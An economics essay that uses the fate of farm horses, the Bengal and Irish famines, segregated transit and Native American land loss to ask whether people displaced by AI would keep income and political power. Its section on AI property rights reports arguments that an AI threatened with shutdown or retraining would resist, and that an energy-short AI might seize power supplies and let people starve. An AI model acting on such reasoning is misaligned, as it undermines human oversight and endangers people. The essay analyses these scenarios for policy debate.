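Everyone in the experiments with AI agents had something to offer a seller, even if only a $100 gift card. The case for relying on markets is weakest for people who have little to offer. Writers on AI most often illustrate this with farm horses, and much less often with the famines in Bengal and Ireland or the segregated streetcars and buses of the American South. The human cases are better tests because the people in them had legal rights that horses never had and, in the American case, money too.

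### Are workers like horses?

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate, predicted that people would become less important in production just as horses had on farms, where tractors first reduced the need for them and then ended it. American farms had about 27 million horses and mules at the peak, towards the end of the First World War. These are approximate figures from the government's farm statistics:

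| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1918 | 27 million |
| 1930 | 19 million |
| 1940 | 14 million |
| 1950 | 8 million |
| 1960 | 3 million |

The number of horses fell by almost 90% in the 42 years after 1918, or about 5% a year. Farmers sent many horses to slaughter, but breeding fewer replacements could have caused a fall this slow by itself. If horses lived for 20 years and nobody had bred any after 1918, none would have been left by 1938.

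Railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, but the number of horses kept growing because carts still had to carry goods to and from the stations. Machines replaced horses in this work and on farms only after engineers built engines small enough for a cart or a plough. In 1900, an observer could still reasonably have concluded that machines create work for horses. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model can similarly rise for years before they collapse.

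Horses also lost the land that fed them. Around 1915, growing their feed took up roughly a quarter of American cropland. As tractors spread, farmers used that land to feed people and cattle instead.

In 2015 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee pointed out that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote. Horses also weren't consumers. Farmers bought oats to power their work, as they later bought diesel, so the oats were intermediate demand, and the economy lost no final customers when machines replaced horses.

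Spending, capital and the vote do not protect everyone equally. Companies lose sales when a worker stops buying things, but they can do well by selling to someone else. Owning capital is a much better protection, because owners can profit from the machines that replace their labor. Many people own little besides their ability to work, so the vote matters most for them, provided that governments still have to respond to it.

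The United States has perhaps six or seven million horses today, more than in 1960, and most are kept for riding or companionship. Their lives are probably easier than a plough horse's, but these horses depend on people with money continuing to like them.

### How can people starve when there is food?

In 1943 a famine killed two to three million people in Bengal, then a province of British India, according to Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*. Bengal's labourers were legally free to own property, work for wages and buy food. The economist Amartya Sen based a general theory of famine partly on this case.

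Sen's *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, a lecture from 1985, starts from the ways in which people get food. A peasant eats what he grows. A labourer has to make two exchanges, selling his work for a wage and then using the wage to buy food. The theory has three parts:

- A person's endowment is what they own to begin with, including their land and their ability to work.
- Their exchange entitlement mapping gives everything they could get for that endowment by trading or producing. It depends on wages, prices and whether there is work.
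- Their entitlement set is the resulting list of alternative bundles of goods. If no bundle on the list contains enough food, the person starves.

"Entitlement" here means what the law lets someone obtain, whether or not that is fair. The theory covers only legal ways of getting food, so it leaves out looting.

Rice prices in Bengal show how quickly a labourer's money can lose its power to buy food. In November 1942, rice in Calcutta cost 10 rupees a maund, or about 82 pounds. Five months later the price had doubled. In the second half of 1943, the black market price reached 40 rupees in Calcutta and about 80 in parts of the east. A labourer with 10 rupees a month to spend on rice could at first buy 82 pounds, almost a pound a day for each member of a family of three. Later he could buy 41 pounds, then about 20, and in the worst places about 10, even though he could work as hard as before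 and nobody had broken a contract with him.

Sen calls the Bengal famine a boom famine. Military spending had greatly expanded the economy, mostly benefiting people in and around Calcutta, and rural labourers had to compete with them for food. Fishermen suffered because they relied on selling fish to buy grain, a cheaper source of calories, and the price of fish fell relative to the price of grain.

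This historical case most resembles the worry about redirected demand. Spending was growing and sellers had customers, but the growth made food more expensive for people who had no part in it.

Famines can also begin with a slump, when people lose their incomes and food prices rise little. During the 1973 famine in the Ethiopian province of Wollo, food in the provincial capital seems to have cost about the same as outside the famine area. The hungry had no money to push prices up. Sen also quotes a passage from Adam Smith in which workers who lose better jobs crowd into the worst-paid ones, wages there fall to bare subsistence, and famine follows. In the automation models, displaced programmers and translators compete for the remaining work in the same way.

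### Did Bengal run short of rice?

Sen's original claim about Bengal was stronger than the theory requires. *Professor Sen's version*, a critical summary, reports that he estimated at least 11% more food was available in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. Others have disputed both the figure and the idea that distribution alone could have caused such a disaster.

*Peter Bowbrick on Famine* objects that no group could physically eat so much that most of the population goes hungry. That is probably true, but it doesn't rule out a famine among a minority. For example, 100 people might have 100 daily rations, each just enough for one person. If the 40 best-paid people eat 10% more than they need, they take 44 rations. If the next 50 keep theirs, only 6 rations are left for the poorest ten, who each get 60% of what they need. Bengal had about 60 million people, and between 3% and 5%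 of them died in the famine.

The evidence that supply fell is a more serious challenge. Ó Gráda's *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (2008), a working paper, examines the official belief that merchants and farmers were holding back plenty of rice. If they were, the government's searches in 1943 should have found it. In June the government sent committees and thirty thousand temporary workers through the countryside, and in August officials visited homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. The rural search found a little over 300,000 tons, hardly any of it surplus, and the search in Calcutta found about a month's supply.

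Other signs suggest a real shortage. Only 43 of the 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July involved rice. If hoards had been large, their release after the next harvest would have pushed prices down, but in early 1944 the price of rice, adjusted for inflation, was about the same as two years earlier. Even farmers of moderate means sold land to buy food, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had been hoarding rice.

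The records are too poor to establish how much rice was missing. Bengal normally grew about 9 million tons, barely enough for subsistence. In February 1943 a minister put the harvest at 6.9 million tons and the province's needs at 9.3 million, while a leading merchant later estimated the shortage at 1 million. Ó Gráda nevertheless agrees with Sen that the shortfall alone would not have killed so many people, and thinks Bengal could have coped with it in peacetime.

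### Whom did the war economy need?

The authorities gave priority to Calcutta, which produced more than half of India's war-related output and employed up to a million people in that work. In December 1942 officials seized rice from mills and warehouses in and around the city to supply what they called the "priority classes". They also removed rice from coastal districts and took or destroyed boats in case the Japanese invaded. The loss of the boats ruined many boatmen and fishermen and made it harder to move food to the villages.

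Bengal could not rely on trade to fill the gap. Officials in Delhi had planned for it to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India that year, but only 44,000 arrived in the first seven months. Neighbouring provinces restricted exports to protect their own supplies. In London, the war cabinet decided on 31 July that India's problem was hoarding. It offered no more than 50,000 tons of wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley, and in September it declined to divert ships to carry grain before the next harvest.

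Sen distinguishes people's "pull", their ability to pay for food, from the "response" of suppliers. In Bengal both were weak. Money for the labourers would have strengthened their pull, and in the example of the 100 rations it could have moved four rations from the 40 best-paid people back to the poorest ten. But money could not have replaced the missing harvest while suppliers lacked boats, ships or permission to export. Giving people an income works best when the economy can still make and deliver what they need.

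The victims had little political power to demand either. Bengal had an elected ministry, but few of the poor could vote, and the government that made decisions about shipping answered to voters in Britain. Censorship made the crisis easier to ignore. The *Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, supported the official line for months before it published photographs of the starving in August 1943.

Democracy seems to help people who lose their place in markets. Sen argues that famines are unlikely where newspapers are free and rulers fear losing elections. As Ó Gráda notes, Besley and Burgess found that in independent India, state governments provided more generous relief where people read more newspapers and elections were more competitive. Politicians in those states risked more by neglecting drought victims, even though the victims were no more useful to employers.

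### What did Ireland export while its people starved?

In 1822, during a food crisis in Ireland, a member of Parliament said that people could not be starving there because farmers had too much grain. The economist David Ricardo, who was also in Parliament, wrote a reply but never delivered it. He saw no contradiction, because Irish wages depended mainly on the price of potatoes. If the potatoes failed, labourers couldn't afford grain, however much of it there was.

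Ó Gráda's *Ireland's Great Famine* describes how a fungus destroyed about a third of the 1845 potato crop, nearly all of the next one, and most of the 1848 crop. Three million people depended heavily on potatoes, and a grown man ate four or five kilos a day. Potatoes were already the cheapest food, so the poor had nothing cheaper to switch to.

In the popular account, Ireland had plenty of food but Britain took it away. IrishCentral, for example, reproduces a list from the Ancient Order of Hibernians that begins with 3,251,907 quarters of grain exported to England in 1845. The figure is plausible, but the fungus did not reach Ireland until that autumn, so much of the grain had left before anyone knew of a crisis. The list also omits imports. Estimates by the historian Austin Bourke, rounded here to the nearest 10,000 tons, include both:

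| Year | Grain exports (tons) | Grain imports (tons) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 510,000 | 30,000 | 480,000 out |
| 1846 | 280,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 out |
| 1847 | 150,000 | 910,000 | 760,000 in |
| 1848 | 310,000 | 440,000 | 130,000 in |

Ireland exported grain throughout the famine, but by 1847 it was importing six times as much as it exported. It also kept exporting cattle and butter, which the table omits. Imports continued after the famine. Brunt and Cannon (2004), in *The Irish grain trade from the Famine to the First World War*, find that imports of wheat and maize rose massively between 1840 and 1914.

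Sen cites Ireland as the most spectacular case of food leaving a famine area because people elsewhere could pay more for it. The figures support him for the autumn and winter of 1846, when the potato crop had failed for a second time and most of the imported grain had yet to arrive. The 280,000 tons of grain that Ireland exported that year would have provided about 1.7 million people with a pound a day for a year. Some of it had left before the second failure, so a ban on exports would have kept only part of it in the country. A ban could not have replaced the potatoes, but it could still have helped during the worst winter.

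The deaths after 1847 support Sen's theory better than the exports do. Grain arrived in huge quantities and food prices fell in the summer of 1847, but people in some western counties went on dying until 1850 or 1851. They had lost their crop and couldn't earn enough to buy the imported grain.

### What did relief policy do?

The prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, bought £100,000 worth of American maize in the first year of the famine and planned to sell it cheaply to keep food prices down, according to UK Parliament's *The Great Famine*. Few people starved that year, although the crop failure was also much smaller. Lord John Russell's government, which replaced Peel's in July 1846, relied mainly on public works, which employed 700,000 people, or one in twelve of the population, by the spring of 1847.

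The average wage on the public works was too low to restore labourers' ability to buy food, the jobs did not go to those who needed them most, and malnourished men in poor clothing had to work outdoors in winter. The government then switched to soup kitchens, which fed three million people a day at their peak. Deaths seem to have fallen while the kitchens operated, though the thin gruel they served was poor food for people so weak.

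When food prices dropped, the government decided that Ireland could manage the rest of the famine locally. It left relief mostly to the workhouses, which local taxpayers funded, and refused help to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre of land. To get relief, a family with more than that had to give up land it would need to feed itself later. About a quarter of the famine's victims died in workhouses, many from infectious diseases.

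About one million people, or one in eight, died in the Irish famine. Ó Gráda attributes part of the death toll to the government's obsession with saving money and its determination to make Ireland pay for the crisis. Some officials also believed that God had sent the fungus as a remedy for overpopulation. Ireland elected about a hundred members of the Parliament in London, but the starving labourers and smallholders could not vote.

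Landlords and farmers still had some use for their tenants and labourers. Rents fell by as much as a third, and farmers faced higher labour costs. But they could turn land over to grazing, which needs fewer workers, and a landlord who evicted his tenants could escape some of the tax that paid for their relief. Those who survived had more bargaining power because labour was scarcer. Even this bleak recovery depended on employers needing people. If machines could do the work, a smaller workforce could not demand higher wages.

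### When segregation cost companies money

Black passengers in the American South still had wages and fares to spend, so they could offer a company something that the starving could not. Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that competition punishes firms for turning away such people. He modelled a prejudiced employer as one who acts as though a Black worker cost more than the wage:

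cost as the employer sees it = wage × (1 + strength of prejudice)

Suppose Black and white workers are equally productive, but white workers earn $10 an hour and Black workers $8. An employer whose prejudice makes a Black worker's wage seem 50% higher treats the $8 as $12, and so hires a white worker for $10. An unprejudiced rival hires the Black worker and saves $2 an hour. The rival can charge less and grow, and as more firms hire Black workers, they bid up Black wages until the gap closes.

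The argument depends on there being enough unprejudiced firms that are free to expand. It also works best when the prejudice is the employer's. If customers are prejudiced, a firm may lose more in sales by treating people equally than it saves on wages.

Roback (1986), in *The Political Economy of Segregation*, studied streetcars in several southern cities around 1900 to see whether segregation laws merely confirmed what companies were already doing. She concludes that the laws forced companies to change. The companies did not start the campaign for segregation, and they sometimes resisted it. Few records of their operations survive, so Roback inferred much of the story from newspapers. The companies had an obvious reason to object. In 1904 the manager of Houston's streetcars complained to the city council about having to "haul around a good deal of empty space", according to The Patriot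 Post (2009).

Suppose a car has 40 seats and the law reserves ten for Black passengers. If 35 white and five Black passengers want to sit, five white passengers go without seats while five reserved seats stay empty. Without segregation, everyone could sit. The company has to run another car or annoy its customers, and the conductor also has to enforce the seating rule. Econlib's *Jim Crow More Racist than the Railroads* quotes a historian who explains that railway companies had made much the same complaint about the cost of separate coaches.

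Boycotts raised the cost further. Black passengers stopped riding streetcars in 25 southern cities between 1900 and 1907, according to Searchable Museum's *Segregation in Transportation*. In Montgomery, Alabama, a white newspaper estimated the damage to the streetcar company at 25%, while a letter in a Black newspaper estimated it at 47%. Roback trusts the lower figure more because the white newspaper had no reason to exaggerate.

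Black passengers who boycotted segregated streetcars in Jacksonville, Florida, could take horse-drawn cabs instead. After the city council passed a segregation ordinance in November 1901, by 11 votes to 6, cab drivers offered them rides across the city for the streetcar fare. Black women threatened to shun any man who rode in the separate cars. A few months later, an Indianapolis newspaper reported that the streetcar company had withdrawn those cars and was treating all passengers alike. The ordinance went unenforced until the state legislature acted in 1905, according to the column *The Enemies of Jim Crow*.

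This is good evidence for part of Becker's argument. The companies' interest in revenue gave them a reason to treat Black customers better than many white politicians wanted. But most of the resistance did not last. The Memphis company fought the new law bitterly, and Houston's petitioned for repeal. As governments increased the pressure, defiance came to cost more than segregation, according to Roback's account as quoted by Econlib (2018), and the companies gave in one by one.

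During these same years, southern states were taking the vote away from most Black citizens. White voters who wanted segregation could get it by law, at the companies' expense, without having to outbid Black passengers.

### What ended segregation on Montgomery's buses?

Montgomery's Black residents began boycotting the city's buses on 5 December 1955, after the police arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her seat to a white passenger. Black riders made up about three quarters of the bus company's passengers, and almost all of them stayed away for more than a year. By common estimates, the company lost 30,000 to 40,000 fares a day, or $3,000 to $4,000 at 10 cents a ride.

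Within about a month, the city let the company raise its fare to 15 cents, but this could not make up the loss. If three quarters of the riders leave and the rest pay 50% more, revenue falls to 0.25 × 1.5 = 37.5% of what it was. To recover fully, the company would have had to charge the remaining riders four times the old fare without losing any of them.

The Montgomery bus boycotters first asked for polite treatment, Black drivers on some routes, and a form of segregated seating that filled from the back for Black passengers and from the front for white ones, so that nobody had to give up a seat. The bus company's lawyer replied that this seating plan would be illegal. By April 1956 the company was ready to go further, and after a Supreme Court decision about buses in South Carolina, it told its drivers to stop enforcing segregation altogether. City officials threatened to arrest drivers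 who obeyed, and a state court ordered the company to keep segregating its passengers.

The boycott had therefore changed the company's position but not the city's. Meanwhile, four Black women, supported by civil rights lawyers, had sued in federal court. In June the court ruled in their case, *Browder v. Gayle*, that segregation on Montgomery's buses violated the Constitution, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling on 13 November. On the same day, a state judge banned the car pool that took boycotters to work. The buses were integrated on 21 December, after the Supreme Court's order reached the city.

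The ruling rested on equal rights rather than the company's losses, and the court might well have reached it without a boycott. But the boycott kept the case in the news, brought in donations and showed how many people opposed segregation. It also gave the company a reason to comply with the order.

The boycotters could hold out because they still had jobs. Their wages helped pay for the car pool, and some white women drove their maids to and from work despite the mayor's objections because they didn't want to lose their help. People replaced by AI would find it much harder to run such a boycott. They would have less money to support one another, and if they made up only a tenth of a company's sales instead of three quarters, the company could ignore them.

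Becker's argument fits Montgomery's bus company better than the city government. The company had little competition from other bus lines, but losing customers still pushed it towards equal treatment. The city's politicians had no comparable reason to change, because few of the boycotters could vote. Market pressure can weaken a company's interest in discrimination without removing a law that requires it.

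Something similar happened in a more competitive industry. The economists James Heckman and Brook Payner found that South Carolina's textile mills hired very few Black workers for half a century, although the mills competed hard with one another. Black employment in the mills rose sharply in the mid-1960s, when the federal government began to act against discrimination. A state law had required the mills to segregate their workers, so this case does not isolate the effect of competition. But it shows that competing firms can leave cheap labour unused for decades when law and custom discourage hiring it.

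### Income, legal standing and votes

The groups lost different things, and what they kept goes a long way towards explaining what happened to them:

| Group | Income | Legal standing | Political power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US farm horses | None of their own | Property of their owners | None | Numbers fell by almost 90% |
| Labourers in Bengal, 1943 | Wages that bought far less rice | Free to trade, but with no right to food | Very little | Two to three million people died |
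| The Irish poor, 1845–52 | Lost their main crop | Could get relief on harsh terms | Hardly any could vote | About one million people died |
| Black streetcar riders, 1900–07 | Kept their wages | Courts allowed segregation | Losing the vote | Some delays, but the laws stayed |
| Black bus riders in Montgomery, 1955–56 | Kept their wages | Federal courts upheld equal rights | Few could vote locally | Segregation on the buses ended |

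The two American cases are the most useful comparison. Both groups had money and hurt companies by organising boycotts, but the courts sided with the passengers only in the 1950s. By then, the civil rights movement was also better organised, and more people had cars to share. Even so, customers' money had little effect on the law in the 1900s, and half a century later the city still gave way only because a court forced it to.

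Legal standing was not enough for the famine victims, because the right to buy rice doesn't help someone who can't pay for it, and enforcing property rights can mean guarding a full warehouse from hungry people. The victims needed either an income or enough political power to obtain relief. Evidence from independent India suggests that the vote can partly make up for a lost income, because governments that feared losing elections gave more help to people whose crops had failed.

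Someone who loses a job to AI in a democracy today is in a much stronger position than any of these groups was at the start. They can vote, go to court and often claim benefits, and they may own a home or a pension. These protections are a good reason to reject the comparison with horses as a forecast, but a weaker reason to trust markets, because most of them come from politics and the courts.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the worst societies of the past depended on people, and so eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. That could take a long time. Britain governed most of Ireland for another seventy years after the famine. In Bengal, dependence on people mainly protected those whose work the war required, and the authorities fed Calcutta's factory workers before the villagers. In July 1943 Leo Amery, the minister for India, asked the war cabinet for grain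 and warned that hunger would make India less useful as a base for the war, but his colleagues still refused to send enough.

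## Would property rights and public payments keep people as customers?

The labourers who starved in Bengal had little to sell except their work. Many people today also live partly on rent, dividends, pensions or benefits, which continue when a job ends. If AI took over paid work, people could remain customers as long as they owned something that paid an income or a government sent them money. Either way, somebody would have to keep honouring the claims of people whom employers no longer needed.

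### Can shared law replace shared values?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what advanced AI will want. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for useful work, cheap goods and safety from robbery. Few would pick a country because its people were weak or stupid, or because they gave the right answers in a survey of values. Someone choosing a place to retire would worry less about work, but just as much about robbery.

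Hanson thinks that living among vastly more capable machines would be like retiring abroad. People would have few skills to offer, but in a very rich economy even modest property could buy a comfortable life. The machines could have almost any goals, provided they obeyed the law and pursued those goals through trade. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he suggests that older generations could also pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to keep particular loyalties. He finds this easier and safer than the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of proving that an AI and all its successors will always have benign values.

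A reply to Hanson, *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, starts from a simple comparison. At first glance, a stronger AI gains by taking someone's property if

value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the owner would produce with it

Suppose a field is worth $100,000 to an AI, taking it would cost $20,000, and its owner would use it to produce $5,000 worth of goods. The AI would gain $80,000 by taking the field. Hanson and Barnett hope AI systems would be deterred because robbing people would weaken laws that the systems also rely on. If that damage raised the cost of taking the field to $98,000, the AI would gain only $2,000, less than the value of the owner's goods, and would do better to leave the field alone.

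Assadi makes a similar argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies, according to Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Assadi thinks societies protect property more because owners need to coordinate than because people are born valuing it. He cites Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who did not object to discrimination against Jews until the Nazis turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. By the same reasoning, an AI that let others rob people would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next.

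### Who would own the capital?

Secure property rights help only people who own property. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) discuss the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a large war interrupts it. He argues that this happens because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, another hammer is worth little and workers become more valuable. But if robots can swing the extra hammers, owners can keep accumulating both without raising anyone's wages.

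Suppose two families each have $1 million that earns 8% a year. The first spends three quarters of its return, so its wealth grows by 2% a year, while the second spends a quarter, so its wealth grows by 6%. After 50 years the first has $2.7 million and the second has $18.4 million. After a century they have $7.2 million and $339 million, and the second family owns 98% of the total. The first family is much richer than when it started, but what it wants has almost no effect on what the economy produces.

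In his introduction to the essay he wrote with Trammell, Patel expects the descendants of "the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors" to eventually control all the galaxies. In an interview for Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell says that investment returns are becoming more private and that inheritance would matter more. If a company stays private while it grows, most ordinary savers can't buy its shares. If work no longer pays, someone who inherits nothing has no obvious way to start saving.

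In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) picks out the essay's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is then "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". Albrecht finds that the argument conflates several questions, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Wear could matter a great deal. If machines earn their owner 30% a year but lose 25% of their value, the owner's wealth can grow by at most 5%.

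Many people would start with very little. According to Federal Reserve figures for 2025, the poorer half of American households held about 2.5% of household wealth, an average of very roughly $60,000 each, much of it in homes and cars. Even if a household could put all $60,000 into shares that paid 5% a year, it would get only $3,000 a year. Much higher returns would help such a household, but not one with no savings.

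### Why give property to AI systems?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose extending property rights to AI. They are concerned with AI systems that can make long-term plans and whose goals differ from ours. Under current law, a company would own such an AI and could switch it off or retrain it whenever the company found a more useful one. The AI would therefore have a reason to resist, and people would have a reason to act against it first.

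Salib and Goldstein score the possible outcomes in points:

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing the ten firms that lay off their customers. A promise not to attack wouldn't solve it, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce the promise.

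Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations already can. People and AI could then make small trades. In their example, each trade gives each side 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each would have 5,001 points, more than it could get by attacking. Rights that only protected AI from harm would not create these gains, and AI might doubt that people would keep respecting those rights.

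The calculation gives trades in the distant future the same weight as trades today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later trades would generally just mean that more of them were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade counts 0.1% less than the one before, the total approaches 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points and never reaches the 5,000 needed to make peace the better choice. Reaching 5,000 requires a discount below 0.06% per trade. At a discount of 4% a year, a thousand such trades a year are worth more than 70,000 points in total, but one trade a year is worth only 75.

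Each side also has to trust the other, because attacking is still the best response to an expected attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 points to each side, a side expects to do better by keeping the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while people could still force AI to work for nothing. Giving up that advantage would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

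Trade also has to remain worthwhile for the AI. Once people have sold whatever resources it wants, they need to offer useful work. Comparative advantage could leave them some work to do, but Salib and Goldstein point out that this depends on what the AI is short of. Suppose an AI wants only to discover prime numbers and is short of chips. People don't need chips to live, so it could hire them to maintain its servers and give them a vaccine formula in return. But if the AI is short of energy, keeping people alive uses up energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a more capable AI would relieve the shortage, for instance by helping to build fusion reactors.

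### What if AI came to own nearly everything?

AI systems that can earn and save might gradually acquire most of the world's property. Salib accepted that this could happen when a reader raised it as an objection. He compared people to South Korea, which trades with the richer United States and has become rich itself. A small share of an enormous economy could still make people very wealthy by today's standards.

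In Windfall Trust's post *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, Salib and Goldstein add that governments can tax and redistribute large fortunes, whether people or AI systems own them. They also argue that giving AI rights would make the economy grow faster, because workers who keep what they earn work harder and have more reason to innovate. They cite an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by at least 39%. The comparison is uncertain because a developer might retrain an AI to enjoy its work, which a landlord couldn't do with a serf.

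If AI systems end up using half of everything the economy produces, people as a whole are still better off once the economy is more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If AI rights raise growth from 3% a year to 5%, the economy takes about 36 years to get that large. But the proposal doesn't hold AI's share at half. If AI systems save like the patient family and their share reaches three quarters, the economy has to be four times as large as it would otherwise have been for people to break even.

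Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI might use its earnings to become so powerful that it would lose little by attacking people and gain nothing from trading with them. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. People might also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI tried to take over.

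These duties answer part of the objection, and an AI with money to lose is easier to punish than one with nothing. But the duties and the taxes work only if a government can enforce them against some of the richest and most capable participants in the economy.

### What happens when the state stops protecting a property right?

Patel acknowledges in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that people's whole stake in the future will depend on current laws, contracts and property rights surviving, because he expects AI to outcompete people completely. Shares that have risen a thousandfold are worth nothing if nobody honours them. He hopes AI systems will uphold the law because they benefit from it. Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks that expecting today's AI shares to turn into ownership of galaxies shows a lack of imagination, since human existence itself is fragile.

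Jan Kulveit also argued in 2026 that most economic models assume secure property. He pointed out that in practice a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company. The right protects its owner only if the state has the force to uphold it, notices when someone violates it, and wants to act.

In 1887 Native Americans held about 138 million acres of land, much of it under treaties with the United States. That year Congress passed the Dawes Act, which let the president divide reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. Many supporters believed that private property would make Native Americans prosperous. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, Native Americans held about 48 million acres, a loss of 65%.

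Most of this happened through legal procedures:

- Surplus land. Once families had their plots, the government could buy the rest of a reservation and open it to settlers. Surplus sales and other transfers by tribes account for about 60 million acres.
- Sale. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. The Burke Act of 1906 let officials end the trust early for owners they judged competent, and they sometimes did so without being asked. Many owners were poor and sold, often for too little.
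- Tax and debt. Land that left the trust became taxable, and an owner who had little cash could lose it for unpaid taxes or to a lender. Sales, taxes and debts together account for about 27 million acres.

Under an 1867 treaty, the Kiowa reservation could not lose land unless three quarters of the adult men agreed. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued, arguing that Congress had approved a transfer without enough valid signatures. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty.

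This is a problem for Hanson and Assadi, who hope that the powerful will respect other people's property in order to protect their own. The courts reliably enforced the titles of settlers who acquired the land. Taking land from Native Americans didn't make settlers fear for their own farms, because the law treated the two groups differently. Most Native Americans were not US citizens in 1887 and couldn't vote for the Congress that divided their land. AI systems could likewise keep reliable courts for one another while the law steadily reduced what people owned.

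The records could also fail. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued the federal government over the rents, oil royalties and other money it collected for Native landowners. The government could not properly account for what it owed them, and in 2009 it agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement.

Anyone who tried to confiscate pension funds today would face opposition from millions of voters as well as powerful investors. But a law could still treat small owners worse than large ones.

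### Why would a government pay people it doesn't need?

Public payments could reach people who own nothing, but such payments depend on the state even more directly. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that advanced AI could weaken a state's reasons for looking after its citizens. Governments build schools and hospitals partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI does the work and AI companies provide the revenue, that reason disappears. People also lose the ability to pressure the government by going on strike.

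Suppose a year of schooling costs $10,000 and adds $15,000 to the taxes a person will eventually pay. A government interested only in revenue would provide it. If automation reduces the extra tax to $1,000, the same government would close the school and invest in data centres. A government that feared losing an election might keep it open.

Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of some states rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. They don't consider the outcome inevitable, and they propose guarding against AI disasters in ways that don't concentrate power, spreading AI that makes people more capable, and strengthening democratic institutions.

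### Does oil money undermine democracy?

The political scientist Michael Ross found that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low, which weakens demands for representation, and can spend more on patronage and security forces. In a 2011 study of oil discoveries, Kevin Tsui estimated that finding 100 billion barrels leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades. Discoveries are useful evidence because they depend partly on geology, though governments also influence how much exploration happens.

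Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the effect in 2011. Comparing oil-rich countries with oil-poor ones can mislead, because an oil-rich dictatorship may have been a dictatorship before anyone found oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over a long period, in some cases back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals. In some of their tests, greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

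Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014 and found that oil hindered democracy, but only from around 1980. During the 1970s, many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and begun to keep much more of the money. If that explains the change, the danger comes from government control of the revenue rather than from oil itself. Anar Ahmadov's 2014 review of 29 studies also found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, though it varied considerably by region.

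Norway was already a long-established democracy when it discovered a major oil field in 1969. The state took a large share of the income and in 1990 set up a fund to invest it abroad. The fund is now worth more than 20 trillion kroner (around $2 trillion). Under Norway's budget guideline, the government should on average spend no more than the fund's expected real return, currently put at 3% a year. Parliament decides how to use the money. Norway shows that an elected government can receive enormous revenue from a resource and still serve its citizens. But Norwegians also work and pay high taxes, so their government has always depended on them.

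In Kuwait and Qatar, foreigners do most of the work, and oil and gas pay for generous public jobs, subsidies and services for citizens. These states support people whose labour they could largely replace, which is the more hopeful side of the oil comparison. But most of the foreign workers do not receive these benefits, and the rulers keep much of the power to change what citizens receive. People could therefore keep their purchasing power under AI and still have little say over how long it lasted.

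### Which payments are hardest to take away?

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, without a test of need or work. A government could fund it from ordinary taxes, from assets it owns or from a tax on AI, and each arrangement gives somebody different control over the money:

| Arrangement | Who controls the money | How people could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income from the budget | The legislature | An ordinary budget vote |
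| Public ownership fund | Fund managers, under rules set by politicians | A cut in payouts, or politicians spending the capital |
| Shares in each person's name | The owner, once any restrictions end | Sale, debt, or a change in the law |
| Tax on AI | Tax authorities and the legislature | Repeal, avoidance, or companies moving abroad |

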